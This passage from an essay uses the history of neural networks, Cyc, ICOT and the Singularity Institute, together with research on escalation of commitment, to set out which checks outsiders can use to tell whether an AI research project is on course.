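A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Researchers show it examples and change the weights when its answers are wrong, rather than writing rules for it. Several separate groups pursued the idea, so, unlike Cyc, it could survive when one of them ran out of money.

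### Left and right in 1958

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, presented a network called the perceptron to reporters in Washington. Nobody had finished building one, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The program classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and got 97 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He also predicted that they would translate speech after one more step, which he admitted was difficult.

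The demonstration supported very little of this. As Olazaran explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped on its sensors. It could learn to tell left from right, but it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions.

Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had encouraged them. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind".

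His rivals got similar press. They worked on symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, the approach Lenat later took with Cyc. In 1970 Life magazine quoted one of them, Marvin Minsky of MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying it. An outsider who thought less of any approach with absurd publicity would have had to think less of both neural networks and symbolic AI.

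### The limits that Minsky and Papert proved

In the simplest perceptron, a single unit adds up its weighted inputs, as a linear probe does, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. After each example, the machine adjusts its weights:

new weight = old weight + (right answer − machine's answer) × input.

The threshold changes in a similar way. Rosenblatt claimed that a finite number of corrections would always be enough. Minsky doubted this at first, but it turned out to be correct as long as some set of weights solves the problem.

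Sometimes none does. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, a rule called "exclusive or", or XOR. With weights a and b and threshold t, the unit has to meet four conditions:

- When neither input is on, the total is 0 and must not be above t, so t is at least 0.
- When only the first is on, a must be greater than t.
- When only the second is on, b must be greater than t.
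- When both are on, a + b must not be greater than t.

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t, which breaks the fourth condition. Training therefore cannot find values of a, b and t that meet all the conditions.

A second layer of units solves the problem. One unit detects when at least one input is on, another detects when both are, and a third outputs 1 when the first fires and the second does not. A reader commenting on Liu's *The Perceptron Controversy* recalls working this out in a few minutes on first hearing the story.

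Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, but only for machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile", and they said that somebody should investigate whether they were right. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a review that they had mistaken a temporary step for the finished design.

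Many researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. A year earlier, Papert had accused Dreyfus of judging all possible computers by the first ones, and readers of Papert's own book now made a similar mistake about networks. Papert later admitted that some hostility had been behind the research. *One AI or Many?* tells the story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, so that her jealous sister, symbolic AI, can keep the Pentagon's money to herself.

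Funding had begun to shrink before the book appeared. A team at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and moved to symbolic robotics. Rosenblatt continued, and when he died in a boating accident in 1971 he was working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak. He never won a grant of the size that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give. Marvin Denicoff, who funded such research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions.

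In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing theories as evidence for their own. This was weak evidence, because hardly anyone was funding research on competing theories.

It is hard to say how much harm the false alarm did. One participant in the discussion of Liu's essay estimated that 1960s hardware could have trained the small networks that succeeded around 1990, if anyone had known how. A computer engineer disagreed, arguing that a network uses all its weights to produce each answer, whereas an ordinary program reuses a small, cheap circuit. If the engineer is right, more funding in 1970 would mostly have produced disappointing machines.

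### The view from 2007

With several layers, it is difficult to know which weights to blame for a wrong answer. Several groups independently found a solution, back-propagation, in the 1970s and 1980s, and it became widely known in 1986. It requires units that respond smoothly, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the answer. For a weight in an early layer,

effect of the weight on the error = effect of the weight on its unit × effect of that unit on the error.

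The program calculates these effects for the last layer first, uses them to calculate the effects for the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

This caused great excitement, and then a second decline. In 2007 an outsider would have found most of the signs of a failing project:

- The forecasts had failed. Rosenblatt's translating machine was decades late, and back-propagation had also disappointed its advocates. According to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, networks with many layers should have given the most impressive results but proved very difficult to train.
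- Few eminent people outside the field supported it. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* describes how Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked networks in 1988 as an explanation of how people acquire language, much as Minsky had attacked them two decades before.
- Funds were scarce. From 1995 to 2007, as Cardon, Cointet and Mazières recount in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), the core group's only support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.
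- A small circle of believers stayed on regardless. When a leading conference refused their papers in 2007, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and their allies held their own meeting at a nearby hotel.

The believers also had an unflattering explanation for their critics. Most of the field had moved to support-vector machines, whose error is "convex", which means it can be pictured as a single bowl where anyone who keeps walking downhill reaches the lowest point. A neural network's error is more like a landscape with many dips, so training might get stuck in a bad one. LeCun said his colleagues were suffering from "convexitis". Karnofsky had worried about the Singularity Institute because its supporters could dismiss people who disagreed as less rational, and an outsider might well have had the same worry about neural network researchers.

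LeCun was right about the dips. The critics' mathematics was correct, but LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, wherever they start. Few people could have known this in 2007. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a computer scientist who took a course at Princeton in 2008 recalls getting the distinct impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

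### Digits, cheques and rivals

The field did have some things that Cyc and ICOT lacked, and an outsider could have found them without understanding the mathematics.

Researchers tested their programs on shared collections of data. In 1989 LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, using 9,298 digits from the US mail. A later collection, MNIST, had 60,000 digits. Anyone could train a program on such a collection and report the percentage of digits it misread. Unlike Cyc's count of assertions, an error rate could show that a method was no better than its rivals, and for years error rates showed this about neural networks. Support-vector machines were very effective on small collections, and the people who worked on them publicized this widely.

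Neural networks also did a modest job that outsiders could check. LeCun and colleagues write that by the late 1990s a system based on a neural network was reading more than 10 per cent of all the cheques in the United States. A bank can count misread cheques, and the network read them as its builders said it would, by learning from images of handwriting. Cyc had paying customers too, but nobody could tell how much its common sense contributed to what they bought.

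The most useful difference was in how the researchers explained their failures. Denicoff said he had often heard scientists insist that they would have succeeded with one more year, or "just one more million dollars". Lenat said Cyc's knowledge base was still too small, and LeCun said there was not enough data. All three explanations are convenient, but anyone with a larger collection of examples could check LeCun's by training a network and a support-vector machine on it and comparing their errors. Cycorp never gave outsiders a similar way to check Lenat's.

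### The 2012 contest

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, built the larger collection, ImageNet. It grew to more than 15 million labelled photographs, although a mentor had warned her that she had taken the idea "way too far". The collection did not favour any one method. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of the pictures, in 1,000 categories, for training. Each program then made five guesses about each new picture, and got it wrong if none of them matched the correct label. In 2012 the organisers kept the labels of the test pictures secret so that nobody could tune a program to the answers.

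These are the best results of the leading teams that year, from the table published by ImageNet (2012):

| Team | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training data | Deep neural network | 15.3% |
| Toronto, with the supplied data only | Deep neural network | 16.4% |
| Tokyo | Hand-designed features and linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Hand-designed features and support-vector machines | 27.0% |
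| Xerox and INRIA | Hand-designed features and support-vector machines | 27.1% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, and Hinton's team at Toronto still won by almost 10 percentage points, while the next three teams were within one point of each other. Luck can't explain a gap of that size. The typical error from chance is

√(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of pictures),

which is about 0.1 of a point for an error rate of 20 per cent on 100,000 pictures, roughly the scale of the contest.

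Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network, which had 60 million weights, in less than a week on two graphics cards, and they released their code for running this kind of network on such cards. They wrote that their experiments suggested faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results. Other groups could test this without much time or equipment. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists networks of the same type from several teams.

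A vision researcher who remembers the announcement told Cardon and colleagues that it seemed to throw out ten years of careful work. In this account, Li asked LeCun whether the new models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. LeCun was exaggerating, because the Toronto team had added several new techniques, but the design did descend from the digit reader. The digit reader was therefore a real first step, unlike the kindness team's chatbot.

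Anyone who followed error rates would have been less surprised. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber points out that a similar network had won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011, making a third as many errors as the nearest competing program. His group built that network, so he has an interest in the story, but the result was public. Neural networks had also been breaking speech recognition records since 2009 and were in Android phones by 2012.

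In 1991, Olazaran argued that scientific disputes end when one side gathers enough allies and resources, and that being right is not enough. This fits 1969 well, when an intuition about networks with many layers helped close down a field. It fits 2012 less well, because LeCun's circle had campaigned for years with limited success before a test that their opponents had also entered quickly changed people's minds.

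The assistants of 2026 are far larger networks, and developers still train them with back-propagation. Networks now recognise faces, take dictation and translate speech, as Rosenblatt promised in 1958.

### Two projects that OpenAI dropped

A company with several projects can compare them with each other as well as with its forecasts. OpenAI set out to build AGI and tried other projects before it built a chat assistant. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform on which programs could learn to use games, websites and other software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, but it later abandoned the platform. It also disbanded its robotics team, whose robot hand had solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. The public learned of the disbanding in July 2021 from a podcast with Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had worked on robotics for most of his time at OpenAI.

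The hand had done what its makers wanted, and OpenAI could have gone on to harder puzzles and called each one a step towards AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes Zaremba as saying that the company could make "gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. Language models could learn from the vast amount of text people had already written. Oitzman's *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021) reports that the robotics team had originally expected to go very far with data it generated itself. Zaremba still believed quite strongly in the team's approach, but he thought it lacked some components needed for AGI.

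OpenAI stopped because another route to the same goal was improving faster, and it could explain why. Cyc's staff had no rival approach inside the company to compare with their own. But Zaremba was speaking after the decision, and such explanations tend to be tidier than the discussions that came before it.

OpenAI also had a false alarm. In a passage of the interview that gwern posted online, Zaremba recalls some colleagues saying that reinforcement learning might be a dead end. OpenAI then used it to play the video game Dota, and Zaremba was surprised that existing methods worked extremely well once the team scaled them up. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train their assistants, so if OpenAI had listened to the doubters, it would have dropped a method it later needed.

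### Winners picked in hindsight

A sceptic can object that this comparison includes neural networks and language models only because they succeeded. Suppose 20 lines of research all publish error rates on shared data, and two succeed. Someone who looks back at only those two will see that both published error rates and may take this for a sign of success, although the other 18 published them too.

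The objection is correct. Support-vector machines had shared data, reproducible results, rival groups and better theory than neural networks, and by 2007 they also had more prestige, yet they lost. They still work well on small collections of data, but one of the pioneers of deep learning in France told Cardon and colleagues that after about ten years of sophisticated work and thousands of papers, none of the machines worked when large amounts of data arrived. The hand-designed features that finished second at ImageNet had all the same merits.

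Some of the methods that lost out were also neural networks. Interest in deep networks revived in about 2006 because of a method that trained each layer on unlabelled data before the main training. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues reported that this first stage was needed only for small data sets. In the same article, they praised networks with a separate memory, which gave excellent results on standard tests and could answer questions about a 15-sentence summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. Today's assistants use a different design, although it shares some ideas with those networks.

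Shared tests and free rivals are therefore poor predictors of which approach will win, but they make people on a losing approach more likely to find out. Cyc and ICOT were chosen in hindsight too, since people study them because they disappointed, but the losers at ImageNet behaved differently from the staff of either project. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman entered support-vector machines for Oxford in 2012 and lost by more than 10 points. Two years later they published one of the best-known deep networks of the decade.

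## Why the people inside carry on

In 2012 Simonyan and Zisserman could see from a published table that another method made far fewer errors than theirs. Lenat's staff and ICOT's engineers never had such a table, so they could explain each disappointment without concluding that the plan was wrong. The best-known psychological explanation for staying with a failing plan is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a plan because they have already put so much into it.

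### Staw's experiment

The idea comes from a role-playing exercise. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to act as the financial head of a company whose earnings were falling. The exercise had three steps:

1. The student read ten years of sales and earnings for two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, and gave one of them an extra $10 million for research.
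2. The student then saw the results for the next five years. For some students, the chosen division had recovered while the other had sunk further into loss. For the rest, it was the other way round.
3. The student divided another $20 million between the two divisions, in any proportion.

About half of the students skipped the first decision and read that another financial officer had made it.

Students who had chosen a division themselves gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money if it had done badly, but only 46 per cent if it had done well. When a division had done badly, students who had inherited the choice from someone else gave it significantly less than those who had made the choice themselves. When it had done well, it didn't matter who had chosen it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people who feel responsible for a loss want to prove to themselves and others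 that they were right.

The percentages come from *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which also points out a weakness in the experiment's design. The students did not know what return either division would earn on new money, so they could have defended almost any split. For example, a student might reasonably have thought that research takes more than five years to pay off. The experiment showed that responsibility changed people's decisions, but it could not show that they were wrong.

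### Attempts to repeat it

Armstrong and his colleagues gave 365 students nearly the same exercise, with advertising or product design in place of research. All the students made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven comparisons, those who got bad news put back less money than those who got good news. On average, the students put back 54.1 per cent after bad news and 55.2 per cent after good news, so there was no sign of escalation.

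Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's scenario in Polish with a final sample of 365 people, about 50 per cent more than Staw had. Participants put somewhat more money into divisions that had done well, and it made no difference whether they had chosen the division or inherited it.

Unlike Staw, they did not ask the responsible students to write down a brief reason for their first choice. Writing down a reason may be part of what commits people to a plan, and the founder of an AI project has usually published a long one. But the omission can't explain everything, because Armstrong's students also had to give their reasons and still did not escalate.

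Other tests have given the idea more support. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose methods the researchers had registered in advance, reports partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment themselves.

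*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for one that was better in every respect. 23 per cent kept the worse lottery. People tend to overvalue whatever they own, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect.

The evidence for Staw's result, that failure makes people invest more, is therefore weak. There is better evidence that some people keep a worse option because they worked for it. That tendency is enough to keep a project going, since a team can waste ten years without ever raising its budget.

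### Nearly finished for years

Students dividing imaginary money are in a very different situation from people running a real project. For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) sent a survey about real projects to 2,231 American auditors of information systems. They chose auditors because they expected managers to be reluctant to discuss their own runaway projects. The auditors estimated how many projects had continued to receive resources when, in the auditor's opinion, somebody should have stopped or redirected them. Their answers suggested that this happens to 30 to 40 per cent of projects.

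One of their examples is a child support system that California ordered in 1992 for $75.5 million, to be ready by September 1995. The project went over budget and ran into political trouble, but the state's technology department carried on as if nothing were wrong until 1997. In April of that year, a committee of the state assembly asked how bad a project had to become before anyone considered ending it. The state cancelled the system in November, after spending $100 million.

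Keil and colleagues then compared several explanations, including self-justification and money already spent. The completion effect, a stronger urge to continue when the end seems close, best separated runaway projects from the others. It correctly classified more than 70 per cent of each kind. Software projects are especially prone to this effect because programmers' estimates of their progress tend to rise steadily to 90 per cent and then hardly move. Some projects stay "90 per cent complete" for half their duration. Lenat similarly described his pump as 95 per cent primed in 2015.

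A team can overspend in this way without any irrational attachment to the money already spent. Suppose a finished system would be worth $30 million, and every year the team sincerely estimates that another $10 million will finish it. Continuing looks like a good decision each time, but after nine years the team has spent $90 million. Its mistake is underestimating the remaining work.

Keil and colleagues also cite the psychologists Conlon and Garland, who suggested that the wish to complete a task can lead to a form of goal substitution, in which finishing becomes the aim. ICOT's inference machine fits this description, because the engineers could finish it, while nobody knew how to finish a computer that understood conversation.

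Hindsight may have skewed the survey, since an auditor who knows how a project ended may find it obvious that someone should have stopped it sooner. The figures are also personal estimates about business software, where goals such as tracking child support payments are much clearer than those in AI research.

### How bad news gets lost

The people in charge may not know that their project is in trouble. Snow, Keil and Wallace studied 56 experienced software project managers and found that they slanted their status reports 60 per cent of the time. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the managers were more than twice as likely to slant a report towards optimism as towards pessimism. More than 40 per cent of all their reports were therefore too optimistic. This evidence also comes from business software, and it relies on the managers' own accounts.

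Some people had good reason to keep quiet. One employee told the researchers about writing many reports and raising problems as high up as possible, until the bosses took the employee to lunch, said thank you and ended the employee's job. Others kept quiet because they sincerely hoped to fix the problem before anyone noticed, and sometimes people do manage that. People were less likely to report a problem when they thought it was their own fault and they still had time to correct it.

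Project managers also said they would be less truthful about a project that was the "brainchild" of a senior executive who had repeatedly championed it. AI research projects are often in this position. Cyc was Lenat's idea and the simulated brain was Markram's, and each man led the people who would have had to tell him it wasn't working.

Bad news that does reach the top may have no effect. Auditors told the researchers that executives often played down or ignored their warnings. Stricter auditing can make matters worse. In several cases in state government, staff responded to auditors' questions by hiding the true state of the project. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or dishonest and questioned them harder, so the staff hid more.

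A report can also be wrong because its writer is honestly mistaken. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) combines the two problems in a mathematical model. It separates error, where a manager misjudges the project, from bias, where the manager makes it sound better than it seems. In the simplest version,

chance that bad news arrives = chance that the manager notices it × chance that the manager reports it plainly.

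A manager who notices 70 per cent of serious problems and plainly reports 60 per cent of those will pass on only 42 per cent of the total. In the published model, bias strongly affects how far reports depart from the truth. In AI research, honest error may well matter more than bias. A programmer will almost certainly notice if a payment system loses payments, but the kindness team could report everything it knew about its chatbot and still give its donors the wrong idea.

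### Colleagues who already agree

Honest colleagues are less useful as critics if they all joined because they believed in the plan. Suppose 100 qualified people hear about a project and 20 find its premise convincing. If the founder hires ten of those 20, the whole team will agree on the premise, even though 80 of the original 100 were not convinced. A new member may then take the team's agreement as evidence that the premise is right, when it only reflects who joined.

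Karnofsky saw signs of this at the Singularity Institute. He thought it was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, and that it gave little priority to engaging its critics compared with engaging people naturally drawn to it.

Every project has to hire people who think the work is worth doing, but people can believe a problem matters without believing in a particular solution. The institute could have hired people who feared unfriendly AI but disagreed with its theory. Amodei and Steinhardt held roughly those views, and the institute heard them as outsiders.

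Secrecy like the institute's or Cycorp's removes even outside critics, because only people with something to lose if the work fails can check it. In an experiment by Harrison and Harrell, which Keil and colleagues describe, people were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they believed that they alone knew its prospects and that stopping would damage their reputation. The experiment changed both conditions together, so it can't show the effect of secrecy alone, but the leaders of a secret project usually face both.

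### When any chance seems enough

Suppose that a team does learn that its prospects are poor. It may still carry on if it believes that the goal is important enough to justify very small odds. The usual calculation is

expected benefit = chance of success × value of success.

A project with one chance in a billion of saving 8 billion people would save eight lives on average. Some people also count everyone who might live in future, which could be 10,000 trillion people or more. The same chance would then save 10 million lives on average, far more than any ordinary charity can save.

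Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging". In his story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number so large that the calculation favours paying.

A team that reasons this way can't treat any result as a reason to stop. If bad news makes success a thousand times less likely, the project above still has an expected benefit of 10,000 lives saved. Its members could agree with every criticism of their work and go on as before. The calculation also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If the project had two chances in a billion of causing the disaster it was meant to prevent, its expected benefit would be negative. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know whether the project is more likely to prevent the disaster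 or cause it.

Karnofsky and the institute's leaders, including Yudkowsky, rejected this argument, though some of the institute's supporters kept using it. Karnofsky would not endorse any project, however great its possible benefits, unless it was credible and had a workable approach. In 2012 he also answered the related argument that donors should support the institute because nobody else was working on the problem. He replied that they could put their money in a fund for reducing the risk of human extinction and wait for a better group to appear.

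This is no reason to avoid ordinary long shots. A one-in-20 chance of curing a serious disease may be an excellent investment, and researchers can notice if the chance falls to one in 200. Tallinn didn't rely on tiny probabilities either, since he put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more.

### The case for persisting

People who work on hard problems have to ignore some bad news. If a sound project meets 20 serious setbacks, and the team has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly giving up at each one, the chance that it gets through them all is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. A team that is only a little too easily discouraged will therefore abandon most of its good ideas. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were right to carry on through years when their rivals' methods had lower published error rates.

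People also make the opposite mistake to the one Staw described and quit too early. In some experiments, people who had spent a lot stopped even though continuing would have been profitable. Experienced petroleum geologists, asked about an imaginary drilling venture, were less willing to pay for another well the more dry wells the venture had already drilled. This may be sensible, since each dry well is evidence about the next. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an innovation manager's past mistake can influence a decision about an unrelated project, and that having persisted too long has a different effect from having quit too early.

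Other people reward persistence as well. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports experiments in which observers trusted people who escalated their commitment more than people who didn't, and gave them 29 per cent more money. The researchers concluded that people who escalate are in fact more trustworthy. But a donor who admires a founder's loyalty to a plan learns about the founder's character, not whether the plan will work. If donors reward that loyalty, the founder learns that changing course may cost money.

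### Deciding in advance when to stop

A team can persist without carrying on indefinitely if it adopts a stopping rule, a condition for giving up or changing course that it writes down before it has results to defend. California's technology department evidently had no such rule, since the assembly committee needed to ask its question.

Laboratory experiments give the idea some support. People who set a minimum target for a product, and agreed to change policy if it fell short, later put less money into it when it failed. But fixed limits can also make people stop too soon. In the experiments where people wrongly gave up, many had set themselves a budget and stopped once they had spent it, even though the next step was worth its cost. These exercises use imaginary companies or small sums and often take only a few minutes, so they are weak evidence about a research team that has to keep to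 its own rule ten years later.

Another proposal, which follows from Staw's result, is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. The evidence for it is mixed. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tried it in a working organisation and found support only under some conditions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a public record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists a 2022 test of changing who is responsible and classes its outcome as mixed. If Białek and colleagues are right that people treat inherited projects much like their own, a new decision-maker will not help much. In an experiment with 100 business students, having another investment available limited escalation. OpenAI also had another investment available when it closed its robotics team.

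A stopping rule also has to allow enough time. Suppose that a sound approach has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a certain milestone in any year and a hopeless one has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to reach it. Here is how often a rule would end each kind of project:

| Rule | Stops a sound project | Stops a hopeless one |
|---|---|---|
| No milestone after 5 years | 17% | 77% |
| No milestone after 10 years | 3% | 60% |

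The longer rule keeps most of the sound projects that the shorter one would cancel, but it also lets hopeless projects run for up to five more years and lets more of them pass by luck. Which rule is better depends on what a year costs and what success is worth. The figures are also valid only if the team can say in advance what a sound approach would achieve, which is hardest for a goal like friendliness.

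The milestone has to be something that only progress towards the intended system would produce. Cyc would have passed almost any test based on the number of assertions. In 1990 Lenat forecast that the program might learn for itself within five years. That would have been a much better milestone, and missing it would have required him to reconsider the plan by 1995.

A similar rule might have ended work on neural networks before 2012. If researchers in 1990 had agreed to stop unless their networks were the best at recognising ordinary photographs within ten years, they would have stopped too early. A project that misses its target could instead have its budget cut to what a few people need to keep trying. Something like this happened by accident in neural network research, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group that few others would fund.

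## What an outsider can check

A stopping rule works only if the team keeps to it. Donors, officials and journalists can't count on the team to do so, and they rarely see a project's internal reports. But they can usually find out what the project promised, how it measures progress, and whether anyone outside the project has tried what it built.

The table compares five cases on six possible warning signs, as an outsider could have judged them on the date given. "Partly" means the sign was there in a weaker form.

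| Project and date | Goal restated | Progress counted in inputs | No outside hands-on test | Missed dates without a testable explanation | Activities unrelated to the goal | No endorsement from qualified strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyc, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
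| Human Brain Project, mid-2014 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Neural networks, 2007 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Lenat never changed Cyc's goal, but he changed what counted as finishing its first stage. The Human Brain Project was nine months old, so it had had little time to miss a deadline. Neural network researchers had missed Rosenblatt's forecasts by decades, but they blamed a shortage of data, and others could test that explanation. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that he had not seen the Singularity Institute say it had fallen short or explain what it would change.

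The first four projects did not build their intended systems, but neural networks eventually did much of what Rosenblatt had promised. A lack of endorsements is the least useful sign for telling the two groups apart, because neural networks had few eminent supporters in 2007, while distinguished foreigners were still praising the Fifth Generation project in 1992. The columns on outside tests and missed dates separate the groups better.

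Five projects are far too few to show how common any sign is, and everyone who fills in such a table already knows how the projects turned out. A failing project can also show few of these signs. Research on sparse autoencoders would have looked healthy in most of these columns, because researchers published their methods and attracted plenty of money, yet the tool did worse than a much simpler one.

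### Why experts keep quiet

Karnofsky had assumed that experts had strong but unspoken arguments against the Singularity Institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains how he came to doubt this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* tested Karnofsky's assumption. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though more carefully stated, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Those colleagues had mostly been uninterested in the argument, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed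 it, rather than convinced it was wrong.

An outsider therefore learns more by asking specialists for their best objection than by counting famous supporters. Before Jaan Tallinn became a donor, he spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none, according to the institute's staff in the notes of Karnofsky's 2011 interview. But he was asking whether the institute's ideas were right. Someone who agrees that a danger is real may still think a particular team has no idea how to prevent it, so an outsider has to ask about the team's method too.

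### How much a sign should count

Suppose that an outsider gives a project a 20 per cent chance of being on course. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each sign then changes the odds in the same way as the result of the kindness test:

new odds = old odds × (share of sound projects with the sign ÷ share of failing projects with it).

The shares below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Say that 90 per cent of failing projects and 50 per cent of sound ones have had no outside test. For a project without one,

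new odds = 0.25 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.14,

chance of being on course = 0.14 ÷ (1 + 0.14) ≈ 12 per cent.

Now suppose that a funder makes every project take an outside test, and that 60 per cent of failing projects and 10 per cent of sound ones fail it. For a project that fails,

new odds = 0.25 × (0.1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.04,

chance of being on course = 0.04 ÷ (1 + 0.04) ≈ 4 per cent.

If a project passes the test, the estimate ends up at 36 per cent. The missing test moved the estimate by eight points, while a result moves it 16 points up or down, so it is better to ask for a test than to draw conclusions from the lack of one.

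A warning sign is weak evidence if it is nearly as common in sound projects as in failing ones. If 80 per cent of failing projects and 70 per cent of sound ones lack endorsements, finding that a project has none lowers the chance that it is sound only from 20 per cent to about 18.

An outsider can also easily count the same fact several times. Secrecy alone could explain why a project has no outside test, no published milestones and no independent supporters. In that case, the second and third absences add almost no evidence, and the estimated chance should stay near 12 per cent. Giving each absence the same weight as the missing test above, and multiplying all three together, would wrongly lower it to 4 per cent.

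### Dates written in advance

The easiest check is to ask for a dated list of intended results before the work starts, keep a copy, and later ask for the result for each item. This would have worked well on the Fifth Generation project. The government's final evaluation left out the 1982 plan's targets for translation and Go. An official with no knowledge of logic programming could have found the gaps in an afternoon by comparing the two documents.

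Cyc also had a usable milestone, which was for its staff to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, was still asking whether this was any part of the goal, how close Cyc was to achieving it, and whether it was too ill-defined to achieve. A sponsor could have found out in 1988 by picking ten of the articles at random and asking the program a few simple questions about each.

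Davis also reports that the dust jacket of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book credited them with a handbook for people doing this kind of work, "2nd edition (1997)". Lenat and Guha explained that this was their publisher's joke and had surprised them, though they thought such a handbook was just what the field needed. No first edition had appeared by 2016.

Teams tend to choose milestones they can reach, such as the Singularity Institute's new website. An outsider should therefore ask whether a project that was making no progress could still meet the milestone. A missed date gives the outsider a definite reason to ask what went wrong, though it doesn't prove failure, since research often takes longer than anyone expects.

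### Tasks chosen by strangers

A visitor who inspects what a project has made can easily measure the wrong thing. Davis explains the problem with two standard measures:

precision = true assertions in the base ÷ all assertions in the base,

recall = needed facts that are in the base ÷ all needed facts.

Checking a random sample of Cyc's assertions can show how many are true but not what is missing, and Cyc's trouble was missing knowledge. People wrote the assertions by hand, so presumably nearly all of them are true, and a visitor could check 200, find no mistakes and come away impressed. Vaughan Pratt noticed in 1994 that Cyc had no assertion that the sky is blue, which he could not have learned by checking the assertions it did have. Finding such gaps requires questions that come from outside the project.

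Nobody has a complete list of common sense from which to draw test questions, so Davis suggested using several imperfect collections, such as the inferences readers need to make sense of short stories. He would have added some subjects that Cycorp thought it handled well and others that the evaluators considered fundamental.

Cycorp could have objected that some of these questions were unfair, and Davis admitted that outsiders did not know what Cyc was supposed to be able to do. He proposed letting the company reject any task, as long as the evaluators published its reasons. If it disliked all of them, it could set its own. IBM had set its own task for Watson, whose victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* impressed people even though nobody knew how much it would matter in the long run.

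Davis also wanted the evaluators to find out why Cyc failed a question. Cyc might lack the necessary fact, or it might have the fact but reason too weakly or too slowly to use it, or reach a wrong answer. Sorting the failures this way would have tested Lenat's usual explanation that the knowledge base was still too small. If many failures had occurred when all the necessary facts were present, entering more data would not have fixed them.

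The evaluation would have taken little work. Davis estimated that it needed four or five experts for several months each, spread over a couple of years, plus about two months from someone at Cycorp. Five experts working six months each would total 2.5 person-years, or about 0.125 per cent of the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc.

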